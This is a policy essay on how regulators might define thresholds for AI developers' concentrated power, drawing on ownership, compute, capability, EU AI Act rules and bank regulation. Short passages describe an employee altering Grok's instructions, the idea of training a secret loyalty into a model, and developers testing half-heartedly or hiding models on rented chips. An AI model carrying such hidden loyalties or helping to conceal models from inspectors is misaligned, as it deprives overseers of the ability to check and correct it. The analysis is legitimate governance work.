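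The number of people who must agree may be a better criterion than any percentage. Zuckerberg can decide a shareholder vote at Meta alone, while at Anthropic it takes four of the seven founders. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of supporting an illegitimate plan, the chance that at least four would support it is about 0.3%, compared with 10% for a single controller. But real colleagues are not independent. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, calls Anthropic's seven founders close-knit, and two of them are brother and sister.

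An ownership test also works early, because a laboratory with 20 employees has owners before it has revenue, a data centre or a finished model. Its founders know from the first day whether they control it.

Nearly every young company is controlled by a founder. Two people who own all of a business that sells AI-written horoscopes control it more completely than Zuckerberg controls Meta. A rule that covered every founder-controlled AI company would include thousands of harmless ones and miss Microsoft, which no founder controls. Ownership makes sense as an addition to a test of what a developer could do with its systems, but it makes very little sense as a separate basis for obligations.

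### Command without shares

Even a perfect list of owners would record only legal rights, which people inside a company may be able to defeat. In November 2023 the non-profit board that governed OpenAI used its undisputed authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who held no equity in the company. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

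A regulator who had studied OpenAI's documents would have known who was legally in charge, but might well have predicted the wrong winner. The episode also suggests formal rights could become more important. Altman prevailed because OpenAI could not function without its staff. If AI replaced most of them, whoever could appoint the board would be harder to resist.

Some insiders can direct a system without winning a dispute over who controls the company. In February 2025, an instruction appeared in Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. If that account is right, the employee needed access to the instructions but no particular shareholding. An employee who trained a secret loyalty into a model would not need one either, and the loyalty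 would be much harder to spot than a sentence in the model's instructions. Finding such people would be easier with a list of who can alter a model, which shareholder records do not show.

Owners can also rearrange their holdings to stay below an ownership threshold. Six allied investors with 4.9% each would together own 29.4% of a company, but none would reach a 5% threshold. Bank law and securities law deal with this by adding together the holdings of people who act in concert. But it is hard to prove that people are acting in concert, especially when they are friends with no written agreement.

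### When a government gives the orders

A government can put heavy pressure on a developer in which it has no stake. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of War, but refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after negotiations failed, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to press reports, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs.

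The department chose to exclude Anthropic instead, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in work for the department. Losing the contract mattered much less to Anthropic than the risk that its other customers would have to choose between using Claude and working with the military.

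Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal judge in California set aside a designation made under a statute that requires an adversary's involvement. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a law that covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

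The dispute is evidence of pressure more than compulsion, since Anthropic kept its restrictions and the department stopped using its models. But Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the ruling would leave future contractors to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the same designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A smaller developer that earned half its revenue from the government might not be able to refuse such demands.

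The department was also concerned about concentrated power. The court cited uncertainty over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, and the department feared that a critical system might fail when needed. Emil Michael, a senior official there, welcomed the ruling because it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command. If an army can't act without a supplier's consent, that supplier has considerable power over it, and in Anthropic's case most of the votes belong to seven people whom the public did not elect.

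The useful facts for understanding Anthropic's conflict with the government were the terms of the contract, the laws available to the government, and how many contractors would have to comply. Anthropic's list of shareholders did not help. A rule could require developers to report any government demand to change a model's restrictions, with a confidential channel for classified work. This would reveal state direction while it was happening, but an official determined to keep the demand secret might order the developer not to report it.

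### If the state were the owner

Public ownership is a useful test of an ownership threshold because it is the most complete change of owner a developer can undergo. Engels and Illich thought large systems would impose much the same discipline whoever owned them. Supporters of public ownership hope that voters could at least influence what the systems are for.

Some proposals would give the public a financial stake. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) suggested taxing companies above a certain value at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. The shares would go to a national fund, which would distribute money and shares to every adult citizen. If a fund kept all the shares it received, it would own more than a quarter of a company after 12 years and more than half after 28. If it passed them on to citizens, they would be richer but have no more control over the company.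 With ownership split among millions of people, the managers would be in charge, as Berle and Means saw at the Pennsylvania Railroad.

Other proposals concern control. Schneier and Sanders want publicly controlled AI. In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match or exceed people at every kind of thinking. Kasy wants the people affected by an automated decision to have a say in its objective. For a hiring system, that might mean giving job applicants and unions a say, which state ownership of the company would not guarantee.

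The US government's recent investments in other industries show that a state's equity is a poor measure of its influence. In August 2025 it took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters, but no significant claim on the profits. A 5% ownership threshold would cover the stake in Intel but not the one in U.S. Steel, where the government has more control.

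Critics fear that full public ownership would merge corporate power with state power. Rose Hadshar argued in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that combining American efforts in a single project would probably make extreme concentration of power more likely. Several companies at the frontier can limit one another, and the government can regulate them all. A single national project would have no domestic rival of equal ability, and the executive would supervise itself. Supporters can reply that a legislature and courts are better checks than competition among a few founders, though secrecy might keep legislators and judges from inspecting such a project.

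Ownership records can miss who has control, as the Bank of England shows. The British state has owned the bank since 1946. Until 1997 the finance minister set the country's most important interest rate, and then the government gave that decision to a committee of nine appointed experts at the bank. A publicly owned AI developer could have a similar rule that bars ministers from changing its models' instructions. But Parliament could repeal such a rule, and the law that made the bank independent also lets the Treasury give it orders in an economic emergency.

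## Capability as a trigger

A capability threshold would apply equally to a government, a founder and a listed company if each controlled an identical AI model. This makes it better suited to the risks of accidents and misuse than to the risk of concentrated power, although some capabilities give early warning of concentrated power.

### Testing a model or estimating its abilities

Lawmakers can base a threshold on measured abilities. For example, evaluators might ask a model to break into 100 simulated computer networks, and a rule might apply to any model that succeeded in 50. But the score depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into each network on any one attempt would get into about 5 of the 100 with one attempt at each, but about 92 with 50 independent attempts at each (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). Better tools and instructions can also raise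 the score, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

Capability tests also need a finished or nearly finished model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and more compute has usually produced a more capable model. Several laws therefore use training compute as a proxy for capability, including California's SB 53, which also uses revenue.

### The European rule

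The European Union's AI Act uses both methods. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model, given its actual capabilities, poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

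The definition is relative but the presumption is a fixed number, so as the best models improve, the presumption covers more models that don't meet the definition. When negotiators agreed on the number in December 2023, it covered GPT-4 and very few other models. By 2026 a developer could pass it with a model far from the best in the world. That much computing costs around $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, a tenth of the cost of reaching California's threshold.

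A relative standard tracks the risk of concentrated power better than a fixed one, but the Act compares only models' capabilities with one another. It treats two equally capable models the same even if millions of people can use one and only ten can use the other.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when it designates a model. Some criteria describe how the developer made the model: its number of parameters, training data and training compute. Others describe what the model can do, including its results on benchmarks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The Commission says in its published answers on the Act that autonomy or tool use can decide a designation.

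The last two criteria concern reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end-users. Both criteria measure size, and they add customers' dependence to what is otherwise a capability test. If 15,000 European hospitals and clinics managed their records with a model trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute presumption would not apply, but the Commission could designate the model partly because of its reach.

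Reach is still not quite a separate basis for obligations, because the Commission must decide each case. The duties that follow are also a poor fit, since the supplier would have to test the model and report incidents but would not have to help a hospital switch to a competitor.

### What changed in 2026, and what did not

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed many of the AI Act's other rules but did not change the 10^25 threshold or Annex XIII. The Commission can still change both by itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

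In July 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Common ownership of the model and the product therefore affects who supervises a company, but not whether its model counts as a systemic risk.

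A panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office on such risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, lists the panel's first subjects as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and "socio-technical" risks, weapons, and loss of control. The Commission does not name concentrated power, though it might fit under the socio-technical heading.

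### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard defence of compute thresholds. Training compute is easy to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. A developer that cuts its training compute to escape a rule usually ends up with a less capable model, so evasion partly achieves what the regulator wanted. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

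*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives a similar list of advantages, though the two papers are not independent, since Lennart Heim co-wrote both. Both describe the threshold as a filter that should pick out models for a closer look. More precise tests should then determine which safeguards those models need.

Most of this defence is about whether officials can measure training compute, not about power. Heim and Koessler come closest to addressing concentrated power when they argue that people will use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. They suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. That would help with dependence on a supplier, but it wouldn't identify a small group with exclusive access to a model.

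### What has happened to the proxy since

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, is the best-known criticism. Hooker argued that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models regularly outperform large old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was about seven months older and, by the usual estimate, took about five times as much computing to train. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does and combine several measures. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the limited purpose of a filter.

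Both papers appeared before the widespread use of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's argument.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer refines a model, out of their count of the computing used to train it. Post-training usually took about 1% as much computing as the main training run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had refined Grok 4 on the scale of a main training run. A count without post-training could miss about half the computing used for such a model. The AI Act avoids this problem because, under its preamble, the count includes all computing used to improve a model before release.

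Distillation from a larger model is harder to account for in a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on 100 billion tokens written by a model with a trillion parameters. Writing those tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold of 10^25, even if the larger model took 10^26 FLOP to train. The small model may have acquired many of the larger model's abilities, but the total excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

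Efficient training can have the same effect. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the compute specified in the European threshold. In January 2025 the company turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming.

Training compute also doesn't measure *inference-time compute*, the computing a model uses while it answers. A reasoning model often does better when it runs for longer, and whoever holds the model decides how long it runs. A developer can let its own copies work on a problem for days while customers pay for minutes. Two users of the same model may therefore have very different capabilities, and neither training compute nor a test at the ordinary setting would reveal the difference.

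These failures are tolerable in a first filter. The developers with the most advanced models still train them with enormous amounts of computing, so a compute threshold will cover them. It mainly misses efficient followers, and a follower that publishes its model helps to spread power. It is more worrying if a small group distils a leading model privately, perhaps with an employee's help, and then runs it on a large cluster, because this could concentrate power and a compute threshold could miss the group entirely.

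### What the experts made of it

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, shows little agreement on compute thresholds. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in September and October 2024, before R1 and most of the evidence about reasoning models.

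They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, on balance, opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42).

No statement divided them more than the proposal to define some thresholds by training compute. The next most divisive was whether crossing a capability threshold should help decide if a developer has to pause. They did widely agree that training compute alone should not settle whether a risk is unacceptable. People who worked for companies also differed from the rest:

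| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to select systems for closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Weak tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 0.67 | 1.46 |

Companies have an interest in these answers, but the comparison is fragile. The private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report here are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that they come from only about a dozen respondents.

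The experts also thought that thresholds need not all concern the model. In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, 14 of the 45 participants suggested thresholds based on the setting in which people use a system or how many people it reaches. This gives some support for looking beyond the model, but few of the suggestions were about who controls it.

### The thresholds that developers set themselves

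The largest developers have published capability thresholds of their own. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* (version of April 2025), Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, February 2026). All three cover help with biological or chemical weapons. Three other abilities matter more for concentrated power:

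| Framework | Automated AI research | Cyberattack | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Dropped in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Anthropic | Yes, with research in other strategic fields | No formal threshold | No |

Automated research is the most important capability trigger, because it could give one company a sudden lead. OpenAI's "critical" level describes a model that can improve AI without people. One sign would be a generation of progress taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could replace any team at Google that works on improving AI. Only Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions power. It covers AI that could do the work of leading research teams in fields where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power.

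AI developers' safety frameworks mainly respond to a dangerous capability by restricting access to it. The developer guards the model more closely against theft and adds safeguards on customers' use, or delays the release. Each step makes sense against terrorists and hackers, but it also leaves the developer's own staff with a capability that fewer outsiders can use. Crossing a capability threshold can therefore make power more concentrated.

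None of the three frameworks has a threshold for misuse by the company's own leaders. They call for protections against insiders who might steal or tamper with a model, but these are meant for employees acting against the company. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of staff assesses the risks and the company's leadership makes the final decision, while a board committee oversees the process. A chief executive who wanted to misuse a model would therefore be judging a risk that he posed.

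Anthropic addresses this danger in a different document, the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It directs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, which is an unusual concession that the developer could be the threat. However, the constitution covers only the mainline models on general release, and a small group inside the company might be using a different model. Anthropic could also rewrite the constitution, so it restrains the company's leaders only as long as they leave it in place.

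### The same model in different hands

A capability threshold could cover automated research, cyberattack and persuasion and still miss concentrated power, because a model's test results are the same no matter who has access to it. A model that can plan a political campaign better than any human team would give one party a large advantage if only that party had it. If every party had it, none would gain much over the others, though all of them might become better at manipulating voters.

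The effect on power therefore depends on who holds the model, which is why the gap between the best system inside a developer and the best one outside it matters more than any single score. These invented cases use the same test, scored out of 100, and a capability threshold of 70:

| Case | Best inside | Best outside | Above 70? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sells its best model to everyone | 80 | 80 | Yes | 0 |
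| Founders keep their best model | 80 | 50 | Yes | 30 |
| Secret model in a backward field | 65 | 30 | No | 35 |
| Everyone has excellent models | 95 | 93 | Yes | 2 |

The threshold covers the first and last developers, who have little or no advantage over outsiders, and misses the one with the largest advantage. Changing the threshold wouldn't help. At 60 it would cover all four developers, and at 90 it would cover only the last.

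Two objections have some force. First, releasing a model to everyone doesn't give everyone equal use of it, because an organisation with 100,000 chips can run far more copies than a school can. People can have similar access to a model but very different amounts of computing power to run it. Second, publishing a dangerous model could let thousands of people attempt attacks that only a few could manage before. A narrow gap in access is therefore not always good, and lawmakers may have to accept some concentration of power to prevent catastrophes.

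However, a developer has options between secrecy and general release. It could give the courts, the legislature, independent researchers and a few rivals supervised access to its strongest system. This would add only a few possible misusers and give several institutions the means to resist whoever controlled the developer.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Restricted releases became important in the AI industry in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers exploited them. This narrowed the gap only for those organisations. Anthropic had a good reason to restrict access, but doing so also gave it the power to choose who would be protected first.

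OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. The result of a capability test would therefore depend on which version was tested, and a test of the public version would underestimate the abilities available to that small group.

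Some models have had no outside users. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Other mathematicians could read the results but could not put their own questions to the model. Nobody's political power depends on these proofs, but a developer could also use an unreleased model for financial trading or political strategy, and it would have no reason to publish the results.

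To measure the gap, a regulator could run the same tests on a developer's best internal system and on the best system available outside. It should test the internal system with the computing power and tools that staff actually use, and without any safeguards that staff can switch off. It could also record how long the gap lasts. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, insiders who were six months ahead could give AI tasks almost three times as long as outsiders could (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). If it doubled every two years, insiders' tasks would be only about a fifth longer.

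Every developer has some gap between its best internal model and its best public one, because it has to test a model before selling it. A rule that applied to any gap would therefore cover every company that trains a model. The rule could instead apply when a company has kept a much stronger system internal for several months and is using it for real work. The regulator should also compare leading developers with each other. If three of them have equally good secret models, the public is well behind all three, but none of them can easily overpower the other two.

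Existing law was not designed to measure a developer's lead in models it keeps for internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of risk from internal use, but not to report the size of their lead. The AI Act mostly regulates models that providers place on the European market. Its preamble exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, then adds that models with systemic risk should always be covered. A developer that kept its strongest model for internal use in the United States could dispute at length whether the Act applies to it.

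### The incentive not to test

Duties that depend on test results also give a developer a reason to avoid testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million and there is a 30% chance that the model crosses the threshold, which would bring $20 million of new duties. Testing then costs $7 million on average, while not testing costs nothing. The developer can also test half-heartedly, with few attempts and poor tools. If the threshold is based on the gap, the developer also has a reason to release a slightly better product, which would make its lead look smaller.

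A law can remove the simplest version of the problem by making testing compulsory, and training compute is a good trigger for that requirement. Under the AI Act, a developer can't avoid evaluation by staying ignorant of what its model can do, because exceeding 10^25 FLOP is enough to create the presumption. But the developer still has a lot of influence over how thorough the evaluation is. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still partly decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they should disclose these decisions publicly. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested official technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep up to date.

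Outside evaluators are the usual answer, because a bad result would not impose duties on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in September 2026, though Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what he wanted was already law in Europe. The AI Office's first binding requests for information, sent on 29 August, covered independent evaluations among other things, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

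An evaluator's usefulness depends on its skill and independence. One that relies on a single developer for most of its income has a reason to be lenient with that developer. The AI Office has held a workshop on the problem, which it describes in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Skill is also scarce. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said in October that the most advanced models were becoming harder to assess, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

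Evaluators would also need to see unreleased systems to measure the gap between insiders and outsiders. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. A resident team could notice when staff began relying on a much stronger model, and could ask who was allowed to use it. It would be harder to deceive than a visiting team that tested whatever the company supplied. But a small group could still hide a model by running it on rented chips elsewhere, so the inspectors would need to compare what they were shown with the developer's computing records.

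## What bank and platform regulation shows about size thresholds

No government has yet used a size threshold to limit an AI developer's power, but American banking law has relied on asset thresholds since 2010, and the European Union has used several measures of size to regulate digital platforms since 2023. In both fields, regulators have had to deal with companies that the thresholds wrongly covered or missed.

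### A bank below the line

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards included stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession, and *liquidity* rules, which make a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a wave of withdrawals. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply strict standards to banks above $100 billion, but it first had to consider their riskiness, complexity and other features.

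Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. It had about $210 billion in assets, below the $250 billion threshold. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits because officials feared that the panic would spread to other banks.

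In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed both the bank's managers and the Fed's supervisors, who had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and to make it fix them. It also found that the looser standards adopted after the 2018 law and less assertive supervision had made matters worse. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks.

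Whether a lower threshold would have saved the bank is disputed. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm’s failure", though they would probably have made it more resilient. The review estimated that the bank, which was not subject to the full liquidity rule, would have been about 9% short of the assets the rule required in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. That shortfall would have put pressure on the managers to act, but they could have met the rule by buying government bonds that were also losing value.

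According to Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), a later report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general criticised the supervisors more heavily and blamed the looser standards only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Davis Polk also points out that the first review was a self-assessment written under extreme time pressure. Supervisors reviewing their own work have a reason to blame the rules, but Davis Polk advises large banks and so has a reason to defend lighter ones.

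The two reports agree about the years of early growth, which matter most for AI. Silicon Valley Bank had passed $50 billion by the end of 2017, so the original threshold would have covered it before it tripled. Under the new rules, the Federal Reserve moved it into a stricter group only in 2021, once its average assets over four quarters had passed $100 billion. Its first official stress test under those rules was not due until 2024, a year after it failed. The state AI laws have a similar delay because they use the previous year's revenue, and the leading AI developers have grown much faster than the bank did.

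Michael Barr, who led the review, concluded that stronger standards should apply to more banks, according to Sagalow (2023). But lowering the threshold would not have shown supervisors what was unusual about Silicon Valley Bank. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the insured limit, and many of its customers knew one another and heard the same rumours. A $210 billion bank with millions of insured savers would have been in much less danger of a run.

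### Two banks of the same size

Regulators already had a more detailed method for the very largest banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from around the world, scores banks by how much damage their failure would do. A bank with a score of at least 130 counts as a *global systemically important bank* and must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* describes the five categories, each worth 20% of the score:

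- *Size*: the bank's loans, investments and other exposures.
- *Interconnectedness*: how much it lends to and borrows from other financial institutions.
- *Substitutability*: how hard it would be for others to take over its payments, its safekeeping of investors' assets, and its work selling new shares and bonds.
- *Complexity*: its derivatives and assets that are hard to value or likely to be sold in a panic.
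- *Cross-jurisdictional activity*: its business outside its home country.

For each measure, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for 75 large banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 1% of the total gets 100 points. They average the measures within each category and then average the five categories.

The Office of Financial Research's *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017) lists the figures for American banks at the end of 2015. Two of them, Northern Trust and M&T, had the same size score:

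| Category | Northern Trust | M&T |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 17 | 17 |
| Interconnectedness | 28 | 12 |
| Substitutability | 201 | 5 |
| Complexity | 9 | 2 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 23 | 0 |
| Average (overall score) | 56 | 7 |

Northern Trust scored eight times as high as M&T, mainly because it processes payments and looks after assets for many investors. A threshold based on assets treats the two banks identically, since both had between $50 billion and $250 billion. Northern Trust also scored higher than Capital One, PNC and U.S. Bancorp, each of which had more than twice its assets.

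The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research concluded that the $50 billion threshold was too simple a measure of a bank's importance. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Bank Size Not Enough to Measure Its Systemic Risk* illustrates the point with a traffic analogy, in which a truck can do more damage than a car, but an alert trucker on an empty highway is less dangerous than a distracted driver outside a school. The evidence is limited because it compares size with a score that regulators designed, and too few large banks have failed for anyone to check whether that score predicts the damage.

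Substitutability is the category closest to the hospital that cannot easily leave its AI supplier. Regulators capped the category because a few banks dominated some services so completely that most regulators thought their overall scores were unreasonably high. Bank of New York Mellon scored 160 with the cap, but the published figures give about 227 without it. In 2016 JPMorgan announced that it would stop settling trades in US government securities, which would leave Bank of New York Mellon as the only provider. Because of the cap, that would not change Bank of New York Mellon's score. The Office of Financial Research argued that it should, since a breakdown at the bank in 1985 forced it to borrow $23 billion from the Federal Reserve.

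An AI regulator that measured customers' dependence might face the same temptation to cap the figure when it was unwelcome. It could not rely on investors to correct the mistake. The Office of Financial Research also thought that risk measures based on banks' share prices were unlikely to detect a lack of substitutes. A threshold based on an AI developer's market value would probably have the same weakness.

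Under the scoring method, banks with more than $50 billion in assets had to report the underlying figures every quarter, and the score then determined which banks faced the heaviest duties. This let regulators use a fairly low size threshold to collect information without treating every bank above it as dangerous. But the US branches of foreign banks did not have to report, even though thirteen of them each had more than $50 billion in assets.

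### How much of the score is size

If a bank's size fully predicted its score, regulators would not need to collect the other measures. The Cleveland Fed found that a bank's exposures alone explained just over 90% of the variation in scores. It also used a statistical technique that looks for a single hidden factor behind all the measures. This factor accounted for more than 80% of the variation and was almost the same as size.

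Money and Banking's *Size is Overrated* ran a similar test on 40 banks and found that size explained 87% of the variation in their overall scores. When it excluded the six banks with more than $800 billion in assets, size explained only 22% of the variation among the other 34. The six produce most of the correlation because they are far larger than the other banks and also have the highest scores. Some of the correlation is also built into the method, since size is a fifth of the score and most of the other measures are dollar amounts, which tend to rise with size.

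Size therefore identifies the largest banks well, but regulators already knew that banks like JPMorgan were important. A threshold has to sort the companies near the line, where size is much less informative. For example, IndyMac and Countrywide, two of the mortgage lenders whose collapse helped set off the 2008 crisis, each had less than $250 billion in assets. Similarly, revenue would easily identify Google and Amazon, but it may reveal little about which medium-sized AI developers supply something that hospitals or armies can't replace.

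Bank regulators have more evidence to help them choose a size threshold. The Office of Financial Research cites a study of what investors pay to insure themselves against a bank's default. After adjusting for differences in the banks' credit quality, the study suggested that investors begin to expect a government rescue somewhere between $50 billion and $150 billion in assets. Regulators have no comparable market price for judging when an AI developer has become too powerful to resist.

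Even with this evidence, experts disagree widely about where to set the threshold. Two Federal Reserve researchers, Wayne Passmore and Alexander von Hafften, tried to work out how much capital would make public bailouts unnecessary in a severe crisis. Money and Banking reports that their analysis would lower the threshold from 130 to between 16 and 52. That would have covered between 12 and 22 of the 40 banks instead of eight, and Northern Trust, which scored 56, would have been one of them.

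The exact threshold matters less when regulators increase duties gradually. Under the Basel method, a bank that scores between 130 and 229 needs extra capital equal to 1% of its assets, adjusted for risk. The requirement rises in steps to 3.5% for scores above 530. A bank just above the threshold therefore faces only a small extra requirement, so setting the threshold slightly too low does limited harm.

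### Who has to prove it

Money and Banking also endorses the legal scholar Kathryn Judge's proposal that banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets face strict oversight unless they can show that they are safe. Size would create a presumption, as training compute does in the EU's AI Act, and each bank would have a reason to make its safety easy to verify.

The burden of proof matters because companies challenge designations in court. In 2014 a council of American regulators used its judgement, rather than a fixed number, to designate the insurer MetLife as systemically important. MetLife persuaded a federal court to cancel the designation in 2016. By early 2018, according to Money and Banking, the council appeared unwilling or unable to designate any more companies outside banking.

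The EU's Digital Markets Act puts the burden on the company. It regulates *gatekeepers*, companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Gatekeepers must, for example, let users take their data elsewhere and avoid favouring their own products. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for a service such as a search engine or app store if it meets two tests:

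- *The company*: its turnover in the EU was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its average market value last year was at least €75 billion. It must also offer the service in at least three member states.
- *The service*: it had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, met these tests through its market value and its number of users. It objected that most of its value came from China, as its low European turnover showed, and that TikTok was a newcomer challenging Facebook and Instagram. The EU's General Court rejected these arguments in July 2024. It held that ByteDance's worldwide value reflected its financial strength and, together with its many European users, its potential to earn money from those users. The court also found that TikTok had quickly established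 its position. A company can rebut the presumption only with arguments that "manifestly call into question" whether it should apply, and the court found that ByteDance's did not. ByteDance appealed.

Other companies have rebutted the presumption. In 2023 the European Commission accepted that Gmail and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although both had enough users to meet the threshold. After longer investigations it also exempted Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A presumption therefore covers some services that it shouldn't, but companies can correct this at their own expense.

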